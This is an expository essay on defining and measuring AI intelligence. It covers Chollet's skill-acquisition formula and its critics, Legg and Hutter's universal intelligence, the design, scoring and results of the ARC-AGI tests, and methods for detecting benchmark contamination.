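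The hard-coded system's priors lower its score both by increasing the denominator and by limiting the generalization difficulty (GD), because the system does not have to generalize to whatever its initial state already explains. GD can hardly be greater than 1 − P, so with priors (P) of 0.9 the score could not exceed about 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11, even if the system needed no practice. The scale has no upper limit, so a score of 0.6 is not 60% of a maximum.

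### Every learner needs some priors

The No Free Lunch theorem seems to undermine this approach. In one version, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible problems with two answers. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of 98 out of 100 photographs and must guess the last two, each of which is "cat" or "dog". If every way of labelling the 100 photographs is equally likely, the four possible pairs of remaining labels are equally likely whatever the first 98 labels were, so any guess gets one of the two right on average. A learner does better only if it starts with assumptions that suit the problem, so a system with no priors would have no ability for the formula to measure.

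The definition can accommodate this, because it counts priors without requiring them to be zero. The theorem also describes a world very unlike the real one. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that nearly all the problems it averages over have no pattern to learn. At most one in 512 strings of a given length has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string, whereas real data usually compress well. In one experiment, they turned tables about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks favoured the correct labels over random ones, even though the tables had no spatial structure.

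This suggests that a single modest prior, a preference for simple patterns, helps with a very wide range of tasks. Such a preference barely lowers a system's score under the formula. H is already the length of the *shortest* program, so knowing to look for short programs hardly shortens the description of any particular solution.

Chollet makes a similar distinction in words, between learning strategies and knowledge of the world. He counts learning strategies as part of intelligence, including the assumptions that the world consists of parts within parts, that events have causes, and that things change continuously in space and time. These strategies make a learner more efficient at almost everything, so deducting them would remove what the evaluator wants to measure. Knowledge of the world, such as how objects behave, helps with only some tasks. He wants evaluators to treat it as a prior,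 and either give every system the same knowledge or allow for the differences. He concedes in a footnote that the boundary is subjective.

Skill at learning is very hard to separate from prior knowledge in a pretrained language model. A model that works out a rule from three examples in its prompt is using a learning strategy, but it developed much of that strategy by reading the same text that taught it facts. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences, and that its larger and better versions did so more strongly. Untrained models shared the preference, so part of this useful tendency comes from the network's design. It is hard to say how much of the rest to count as skill at learning and how much as knowledge of what text is usually like.

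An evaluator also has to decide when a language model's practice begins. If it begins with the finished model, everything relevant the model learned in pretraining counts as priors. If it begins with the untrained network, the priors are small, but the pretraining text becomes part of the curriculum and counts as experience. The information lowers the score either way, but the total of priors and experience can differ a great deal. A network that needed to read a fact a thousand times before retaining it accumulates experience at each reading, while the finished model's priors include the fact only once.

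### What nobody can compute

No program can calculate H for every string. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run for a very long time without printing anything, and there is no general method for determining which will eventually stop. A search can lower the upper limit on H by finding shorter programs, but it can't show how far above the true value that limit is. The logician Yuri Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, gives a short proof that no computable function stays within any fixed distance of H. This is a serious problem for the formula because its terms are fractions, and upper limits on both the numerator and the denominator barely constrain a fraction's value.

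The usual reply is that a definition does not have to be a test. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defend their uncomputable definition of intelligence by comparing it with the definition of randomness. A random sequence has no regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every kind, so statisticians run a limited set of tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. On this view, it is better to keep the strict definition and improve the tests.

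That is a fair defence of using H to state what evaluators are looking for, but any score for a real system still depends on a substitute for H. Chollet acknowledges that priors are hard to quantify and advises controlling them by building tests whose required knowledge is explicit and the same for everyone. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) offers another substitute. Its tasks combine rules in small artificial worlds, and it measures difficulty by how many rules, and which ones, the experimenters withhold during training. Anyone can count the withheld rules, but the count doesn't measure the difficulty of tasks outside those worlds.

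Gurevich thinks the mathematics is not important to Chollet's approach. He notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it, and suggests reading it as inspiration. He likes the underlying idea and accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that it is the whole of intelligence.

### The choice of reference machine

H also depends on the choice of universal computer or, equivalently, programming language. Switching languages changes H by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, whatever the string. Mathematicians normally regard this as harmless, but the constant can greatly change a ratio even when it makes little difference to a length.

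In Gurevich's example, the numerator of the difficulty fraction is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits in one language, so GD is 0.01. If every complexity is a million bits greater in another language, GD there is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1. The task and the system are the same, but the change of language raises the measured need for generalization from almost none to almost the maximum.

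The second language is very contrived, like one in which every program has to begin with a million-bit password. If a language instead adds 10 bits to every program and the solution takes 10,000, a difficulty of 0.1 becomes 1,010 / 10,010, which is still about 0.1. The choice of language therefore matters most when solutions are short. It could matter a lot for a small puzzle whose rule takes a few lines of code, and much less for driving a car.

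Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, make a similar argument about prediction. With little data, one can always find a machine that supports any given prediction, but the choice of machine matters less as the data grow, and its influence fades sooner if one first supplies existing scientific knowledge. A measure of intelligence can't use existing knowledge this way without adding a large body of priors.

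One proposal for agreeing on a natural machine is to accept only machines that a simple reference machine can imitate with a short program. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that somebody then has to choose the reference machine. In practice, an evaluator could fix an ordinary programming language in advance and check whether the ranking of systems stays the same with a different language.

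### Who chooses the tasks

The evaluator chooses the formula's scope and the values ω<sub>T</sub>, and these choices can determine which system scores higher. Suppose system A scores 0.6 on a navigation task and 0.1 on a language task, while system B scores 0.1 on navigation and 0.6 on language. If both tasks have a value of 1, the systems tie at 0.35. If the evaluator raises the value of navigation to 2, A gets 0.65 and B gets 0.4.

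Chollet accepts that the values are subjective. He argues that a measure must be relative to some scope, and that the useful scope for AI is the range of tasks people can take on. Human intelligence is specialised too. People are good at finding short routes through a set of points on a map, for example, but at finding the longest route they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. He therefore compares systems only within a shared scope, and ideally with similar priors.

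Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that this is a contradiction, because if human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, a measure based on it should not claim to measure general intelligence. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have responded to this line of argument by saying that the brain is general in a stronger sense, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are limited.

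The objection is mainly to the word "general", so it does little to weaken the formula, whose notation specifies the scope. Goldfeder and colleagues favour measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to what Chollet wants. But unless the evaluator also accounts for priors, a system would score higher if its developers had prepared it for the tasks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related complaint that this family of definitions may end up measuring aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. Any test with a narrow set of tasks carries that risk. The formula allows a scope of any breadth, so the evaluator has to show that the test's tasks represent the scope the claim covers.

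The evaluator also chooses the required skill level, θ<sub>T</sub>. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines one student who learns quickly but slows down after mastering 90% of a subject, and another who starts slowly but is faster from that point on. Which of them learns more efficiently depends on the required skill level. The formula gives an answer for each level, so an evaluator should report the level used or show results for several.

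### Efficiency and the ordinary idea of intelligence

Chen also objects that, because children learn better than adults in many ways, the definition implies that intelligence declines with age. Dividing by priors lowers adults' scores further, since they start with more knowledge. Supporters of the definition can accept this conclusion, because psychologists already distinguish fluid intelligence, the general ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill. But "intelligence" in ordinary speech covers both, and a company choosing an adviser would usually want the knowledgeable adult.

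*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) takes the opposite view of learning. It counts a language model as intelligent in a subject if the model reliably gives correct answers, even when its parameters are fixed and it cannot learn. It treats the speed of acquiring a skill as a separate dimension. A fixed model can still use new information in its prompt, so it is somewhat more able to learn than the example supposes. Still, it makes sense for evaluators to keep the two dimensions apart, since a system can be highly skilled but have very little ability to gain more skill.

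When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant asked in return what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. He was asking for the kind of validity evidence that psychologists expect of any construct. If the definition describes a real property of AI systems, then systems that learn one set of unfamiliar tasks efficiently should also learn others efficiently, but the formula alone cannot show whether they do.

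### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter had already proposed a formula that leaves priors out altogether. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions, such as a game, a maze or a job. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

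Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here E is the set of all environments a computer could simulate in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, which Chollet writes as H. The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with each extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

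Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is fairly complex and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in any other environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude agent that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, and tries something random a tenth of the time. This agent outranks Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in a vast number of environments.

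Deep Blue is therefore not intelligent under either definition. For Legg and Hutter its skill is too narrow, while for Chollet the skill also came from the engineers. If developers wrote a separate routine for each of the ten thousand simplest environments, their system would have high universal intelligence by Legg and Hutter's definition, because those environments carry much of the total weight. Under Chollet's formula it would score close to zero on each of them, because the routines are priors.

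Legg and Hutter partly share Chollet's intuition. They write that being able to deal with a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience, not intelligence. Yet their formula adds up reward from the first moment, so an agent that already knows what to do scores at least as well as one that has to find out. Their measure therefore better suits an evaluator who wants to know how much a system can achieve across many tasks, while Chollet's better suits one who wants to know how the system would cope with tasks its developers had not prepared it for.

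Universal intelligence can be a useful scale even if no agent reaches the top of it. Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless reject it as infeasible, because no agent with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that this choice can bring the score of any computable way of behaving arbitrarily close to the maximum, and the score of AIXI, the theoretical agent that the 2007 paper describes as perfect, arbitrarily close to the minimum.

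Leike and Hutter choose a machine that gives most of the weight to one peculiar environment. It behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, such as never moving, and permanently stops giving reward once the agent does anything else. On that machine, an agent that never moves gets an excellent score. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". In prediction, the effect of the choice of machine fades with more data, but here it persists because an agent that expects to lose all its reward never tries the actions that would show it was wrong.

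In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a practical test by running agents in environments generated from random short programs. They had to choose a programming language, and the scores depend on that choice.

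## The ARC tests, which assume only basic knowledge shared by all people

Along with his formula, Chollet published a test in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. It follows his advice to control priors by requiring only knowledge that every test-taker has. A vocabulary quiz favours people who read a lot, but they have no advantage on a puzzle about coloured squares if solving it takes only ideas that small children have. The organisers now call this test ARC-AGI-1. They released ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same type of puzzle, in March 2025, and ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games, in March 2026.

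In the formula's terms, such a puzzle requires few priors, and showing only a handful of examples limits the experience it provides, so success should depend mostly on generalization. But the designer can't control what knowledge or practice a test-taker brings to the puzzle. Practising on similar puzzles gives a person an advantage, and developers can train a machine on millions of them.

### Core Knowledge

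Chollet took his list of shared knowledge from developmental psychology, where Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler call it Core Knowledge. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe it as knowledge that all people share and that children typically acquire before the age of four. The ARC tests draw on five parts of it:

- objects, which hold together, can move and collide, and still exist when something hides them
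- agents, meaning objects that act with intent and pursue goals
- number, limited to counting and simple arithmetic with whole numbers
- space, including symmetry, rotation, holes, connectedness and the difference between inside and outside
- simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing, which matters mainly in the games of ARC-AGI-3

The strategy requires only that everyone has this knowledge by the time they take the test, whether or not they were born with it. Because a machine may not have it, Chollet published a set of training puzzles that together use all the Core Knowledge the test requires, so that developers could teach that knowledge to their systems.

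Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed how heavily people rely on prior knowledge in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a simple game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, then made versions that hid some visual cues. In one version, plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures, so the key no longer looked like a key. People finished the original in about two minutes, but could take more than twenty when cues were hidden. General prior knowledge was critical, such as recognising which parts of the screen are objects and expecting things that look alike to behave alike.

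This makes ordinary video games a poor way to compare how fast people and machines learn. A person who takes the key to the door has learned very little in those two minutes, because they already knew what keys are for. The ARC tests leave out such cultural cues but keep general ones, so people still have an advantage over a machine that lacks the concept of an object.

### One task from start to finish

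ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tasks have the same form as the ConceptARC puzzles, usually with about three pairs of example grids. Each grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts.

One of the easier public tasks has five pairs. In one of them, the input is a 3 × 3 grid with three yellow cells, and the output is a 9 × 9 grid. Here "#" stands for yellow and "." for black:

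```
Input        Output

# . #        # . # . . . # . #
. . .        . . . . . . . . .
. # .        . # . . . . . # .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . # . # . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . # . . . .
```

The output is three times as wide and three times as tall as the input, which suggests dividing it into nine blocks. Copies of the input fill the two top corners and the middle of the bottom row, which is where the input has its yellow cells. The other six blocks are empty. The rule could therefore be to replace each coloured cell with a copy of the whole input and each black cell with an empty block.

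A solver who saw only this pair might conclude that the copies always go in those three places. The other pairs rule that out, because some of them have five or seven coloured cells and as many copies. The test grid has orange cells at the left and right of the top two rows, and at the left and middle of the bottom row. The correct answer therefore has six copies, with a total of 36 orange cells. All 81 cells must be right for the answer to receive any credit.

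The solver needs to recognise a shape, copy it and match positions at two different scales. The task requires no language or factual knowledge, and no other task in the set has quite the same rule.

ARC-AGI-2 tasks usually combine several rules. People took about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the third test. Yet the published human score for ARC-AGI-2 is 100%, higher than the 97% and 98% scored by two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The 100% means only that at least two people solved each task, as *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains. Ten people who each solved half the tasks could reach 100% between them, so a machine that scores 90% may be well ahead of a typical person.

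### Hand-written operations and o3

The organisers keep some tasks private to stop developers from storing the answers. They use a separate, semi-private set to test commercial models that run only on their developers' servers, because sending tasks to those servers carries some risk of a leak.

The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by brute force. It tried many combinations of hand-written grid operations, looking for one that turned every example input into its output. Like Evans's ANALOGY, the program built a new rule for each problem from parts that a person had chosen. Much of the program's knowledge came from that choice, because the search could succeed only if the library of operations included the ones a puzzle needed.

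This approach dominated for three more years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates that simple enumeration could score up to 50%, and reports that by the end of 2024 a large combination of low-compute competition entries could solve 81% of the private tasks. A good part of ARC-AGI-1 therefore required little more than a search through suitable operations.

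Language models did much worse at first. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks when it generated six solutions for each task, and 87.5% when it generated 1,024. A person would do a task for about $5, while ARC Prize later estimated that o3 cost about $26 per task with six solutions and $4,560 with 1,024.

ARC Prize didn't know how o3 worked, but its best guess was that the model searched through many possible chains of reasoning, each a kind of program in ordinary language, and used another model to judge which were promising. On this account, o3 got the parts of these programs from pretraining and from worked examples of human reasoning, and combined them in new ways for each puzzle.

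OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. This was legitimate, since Chollet published them to teach Core Knowledge. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it did not know how much the puzzles had contributed. OpenAI released a different version in April 2025.

Even so, o3's score is good evidence of an ability that GPT-4o lacked. GPT-4o had also learned from an enormous body of text but scored only 5%, so knowledge from text was not enough to do well on the test. o3's score does not show how efficiently it learned, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how much relevant training it had received.

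The scores of reasoning models dropped sharply when ARC-AGI-2 appeared. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the blogger mvakde argues that if those models had learned to reason in general, a good score on the first test should have carried over to the second. The drop suggests that they had learned something specific to the first test. But ARC-AGI-2 takes people ten times as long as ARC-AGI-1, so even a good general reasoner would probably have scored lower on it.

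### Synthetic puzzles and small networks

The 2025 competition used ARC-AGI-2. NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won with 24.03% on the private tasks, at a cost of about $0.20 per task. The team used a language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and first trained it on a large number of synthetic puzzles. During the test, the program adjusted the model's parameters further for each new puzzle, using that puzzle's own examples. This technique, called test-time training, had already raised the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5% in 2024.

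Test-time training is close to what Chollet wanted to measure, since the system acquires a skill from a few examples of an unfamiliar task. But the synthetic puzzles give the model far more practice than a person gets, and a team that generates enough of them may cover many of the rules in the private set without seeing it. The final score does not show how much each stage contributed.

Networks that start with random parameters make it easier to separate ability from built-in knowledge, because they have no knowledge from pretraining. The purest case is CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, which has only 76,000 parameters and trains on a single puzzle at a time. For about 20 minutes it searches for the shortest description of that puzzle's grids, a practical substitute for the shortest program in Chollet's formula. It then gives its answer and starts the next puzzle from scratch. Chollet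 and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC still has priors, in the design of its network and its preference for short descriptions. But its developers gave it no library of operations and no practice puzzles, and it roughly matched the 2020 winner's score, although on a different set of tasks. It is probably the best evidence from the first two tests that a machine can start with very little knowledge and learn a rule from a few examples.

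The network that mvakde describes scored higher by learning from many puzzles at once. It is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, and training it from scratch took an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. mvakde then changed parts of the method to see how much each contributed.

| Version of the network | ARC-AGI-1 score |
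|---|---|
| Full method | 44% |
| Separate training on each puzzle | 20% |
| Cell positions given as a single sequence | 24% |
| No label to identify each puzzle | 24% |

More than half the score therefore depended on practice with other puzzles. Another 20 points depended on how the network received the position of each cell. A person can see which cells in a grid are above or beside each other, but a network that receives the cells as one long line has to learn this. A developer who supplies the layout is giving the network some Core Knowledge.

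A parameter count can understate how much knowledge a system stores. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the 2025 competition's prize for best paper, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with a network of only 7 million parameters. mvakde objects that its training also adjusts more than 100 million other values, which makes it more like a lookup table than readers would expect from the parameter count. These values can hold knowledge too, so an evaluator measuring how much the system stores should count them.

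*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network that looks for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It repeatedly changes its candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on Core Knowledge, guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per task.

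That percentage is lower than the 2020 winner's, but the test was much harder, and its designers had removed puzzles that brute force could solve. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's system, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so the two systems must solve partly different puzzles.

It is debatable whether AlexNot's detectors give it an unfair advantage. People also bring Core Knowledge to the test, so a developer who writes exactly that knowledge into a program only puts the machine on an equal footing. But objects and symmetry can appear in a grid in many ways, and a developer who has studied the public puzzles knows which of them matter, so the program may contain more than Core Knowledge.

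### The 2026 competition

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks, the threshold for the grand prize, in ARC-AGI-2's second year of competition. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, had the best score, 91.25%. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%.

Teams could not send the puzzles to a leading commercial model, because ARC Prize requires entries to run without internet access and teams to publish their code before they receive official private scores. They could still use language models whose parameters are public, and these had improved a great deal since 2025.

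*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on four graphics cards. For each puzzle, several agents separately write and test programs that transform the grids. Another stage then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. For one of the final submissions, Frieder trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

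Both this system and the 2020 winner search for a program that explains the examples. A person had to write the grid operations in advance for the 2020 winner, while the model in the 2026 system could write whatever operations it needed because it had already learned to program. The developer supplied less knowledge by hand, but the model had learned far more in training than ARC puzzles require.

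A network with much less prior knowledge also improved on the 2025 result. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The gap between that score and 91.25% roughly indicates how much the larger systems gained from pretraining, though they also differed in other ways.

The 2026 results are strong evidence that AI systems can discover an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, since nobody had published the rules of the private puzzles. They are weaker evidence of developer-aware generalization, because developers had seven years to study this type of puzzle and could generate as much practice material as they could afford.

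### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. Each task is a game on a 64 × 64 grid with 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

A player might press a key, see a block move and conclude that they control it. They might then move it against various shapes to find out which stop it, which change and which end the level. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a route to it. A puzzle from the first two tests requires only some of this, because the examples contain all the evidence and the goal is always to produce the right grid.

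The first level of each game is easy enough that random play sometimes succeeds. Later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, to make sure a player could not win any later level by luck. They also banned letters, numerals, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, and conventions such as green for "go". The ban removes many of the cultural cues that Dubey and colleagues had hidden from their players.

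There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, half of which are semi-private, whereas in ARC-AGI-2 public tasks outnumbered private ones by roughly ten to one. The private games are harder than the public ones and use a wider range of mechanics, most of which don't appear in the public games. The designers made them different because private tasks offer little protection if they closely resemble the public ones. A developer can generate millions of similar tasks and train a model on them, and there are signs that this happened with the earlier tests.

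A score on the public games means very little. ARC Prize showed this when it released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying moves people had made. The program is a very small version of the lookup table Block imagined.

The designers also checked that their games were different from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Suppose each game takes 1,000 lines to solve separately, or 2,000 lines for both. If a single program of 1,000 lines can solve both, the second game adds almost nothing to the first, and the pair fails the check.

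This check applies the idea of relative complexity from Chollet's formula, using actual programs in place of the shortest possible ones, but its threshold is lenient. Two 1,000-line solutions that share 800 lines would still pass, because they could be combined into a program of 1,200 lines, which is only 40% shorter than the two separate solutions together. The check also compares the games only with each other, so the designers had to rely on their own judgement to keep them different from existing video games.

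### Human baselines and the score

ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They had no training and received no instructions. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one. A typical person would complete fewer than 100% of them.

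The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with human players. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and uses the middle person's count as the baseline. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline is the third-lowest count. People who gave up are left out, so the baseline represents an average successful player rather than an average person. On late levels that only two or three people reached, it may represent quite a good player.

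In the version of *ARC-AGI-3* dated 20 April 2026, the score for level *l* is

S<sub>l</sub> = [min(1.15, h<sub>l</sub> / a<sub>l</sub>)]²

where h<sub>l</sub> is the human baseline and a<sub>l</sub> is the number of actions the AI system took. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level it doesn't complete scores zero. The limit of 1.15 prevents a system that finds a trick on one level from making up for poor play on the others.

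The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. It is capped at the weighted share of levels the system completed. The overall score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

Suppose a system plays a game with five levels and fails the last one.

| Level and weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
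|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 40 | failed | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.25 and the weights to 15, so the system gets 6.25/15, or 41.7%. The cap has no effect here because the system completed levels worth 10/15, or 66.7%. Without the squaring, it would have scored 50%.

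The published rules are inconsistent. The text gives 115% as the highest possible score for a level, but the equation squares 1.15, which gives 132%. This matters when a system is better than people on some levels and worse on others. A system that took half as many actions as people on the first four levels and twice as many on the fifth would score 96.5% by the equation and 85% by the text.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a system when it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. Stopping it has little effect on the score, because a system that finished at that point would get only about 4% for the level.

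### Actions and computation

Only moves that a system submits to the game count as actions. Between moves, it can reason for any length of time, run its own tools and reconsider its plans without lowering its score. ARC Prize considered other measures of efficiency, including time, computation and risk, but chose actions as a single measure that works for both people and machines.

Counting actions but not computing time makes sense if the aim is to measure how much experience a system needs. A player has to act to get new information about the rules, because thinking harder cannot reveal what an untested key does. A system that tries everything blindly will use many actions and score badly. Chollet's formula also leaves out computing time.

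But extra computation can still reduce the number of actions. Once a system has worked out the rules of a game, it can try thousands of sequences of moves in its own simulation and submit only the shortest one that works. It would beat a person who plans three or four moves ahead, even if both learned the rules equally fast. Extra computation also helped o3 on the first test, where generating 1,024 solutions for each task instead of six raised its score by almost 12 points, though the puzzles gave it no more information.

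The number of actions also combines learning the rules with carrying out the solution. Suppose one level takes 30 moves for someone who already knows the rules and another takes 5. On each level, people use 10 extra moves to explore and an AI system uses 20. On the long level, the system takes 50 actions to the human 40 and scores 64%. On the short one, it takes 25 to the human 15 and scores 36%. The scores differ only because one solution is longer, since the amount of exploration is the same on both levels. ARC Prize estimates the shortest possible solution for its games, so it could subtract those moves and compare exploration separately, although the estimates may not be exact.

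An action is also a rough unit of experience in Chollet's sense, because actions differ in how much information they provide. Walking across an empty room takes as many actions as the room is wide and provides almost no new information, while a single click might set off an animation that reveals how the whole game works.

The score doesn't account for computation, so ARC Prize reports the cost of each run next to it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games for about $26,000, or roughly $470 for each of the 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $20 a game at most. Computing prices fall quickly, so this comparison will go out of date much sooner than a comparison of actions.

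The number of actions does not measure what a system learned before its first move. A model trained on thousands of similar games may recognise a mechanic after two key presses, where a newcomer needs twenty, and it would score as if it had learned quickly. The result therefore still depends on how different the private games are from anything in the model's training.

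## Separating ability from what was in the training data

The doubt about the ARC games applies to every test of a language model, because a good score may come from something in the model's training data. One GSM8K problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The training data might have included this exact problem with its answer, 624, or thousands of similar word problems, or only general facts such as what a letter is and that a year has 52 weeks.

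If a model has seen a copy of a test item, its right answer is almost no evidence of ability. Practice on the type of task is legitimate, much as it is for a student who works through old exam papers, but it makes a model that has practised look better than an equally able one that hasn't. Users usually want a model to have general knowledge of the field. That knowledge is a problem only when an evaluator wants to know whether the model can reason about something unfamiliar.

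*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes tests whose questions are new but whose source material is in the training data. For example, someone might write a question today about a medical study from 2020. Even if the question is kept secret, a model can answer it by recalling the study.

### Searching for copied items

When developers publish their training data, evaluators can search it for test items. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a large open collection of web text. It classed 27.7% of the items in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, as contaminated, along with 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. Most leading companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot run this check on their models.

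A search for matching text also misses reworded copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for these in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They searched all the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data. They found duplicates for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and for every item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. They then tried the filters developers have described for removing test items from training data, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

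The MBPP result is less worrying than it sounds. One of the problems asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that a large collection of code would very likely include. The CodeForces result is more worrying because contest problems are supposed to require a new idea, although the easier ones were more likely to have duplicates.

A small experiment in *CoEval* (2026) measured how much memorising test questions raises a score, which finding copies of them in the training data does not show. The researchers trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions, then compared it with a much stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, on those questions and on 100 new ones.

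| Model | 200 public questions | 100 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5% | 81% |
| Small model before training | 62.5% | 53% |
| Small model after training | 100% | 74% |

The small model appears to be the better of the two on the public questions but not on the new ones. Its score was 26 points lower on the new questions, and memorisation accounts for about 16 of those points. The other 10 or so were there before training, evidently because the new questions were harder for it. But training also raised its score on questions it had never seen by 21 points, so it gained more from practice with this kind of question than from knowing the answers.

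### Fresh tests that match the old one

An evaluator who can't see a model's training data can write a new test that closely resembles an old one and check whether the model scores lower on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write new problems without help from language models and called the resulting test GSM1k. They discarded drafts with errors, then selected from the remainder so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts.

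They also checked that GSM1k was as hard as GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two early models trained on text from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets, though models that weak solve few problems of either kind.

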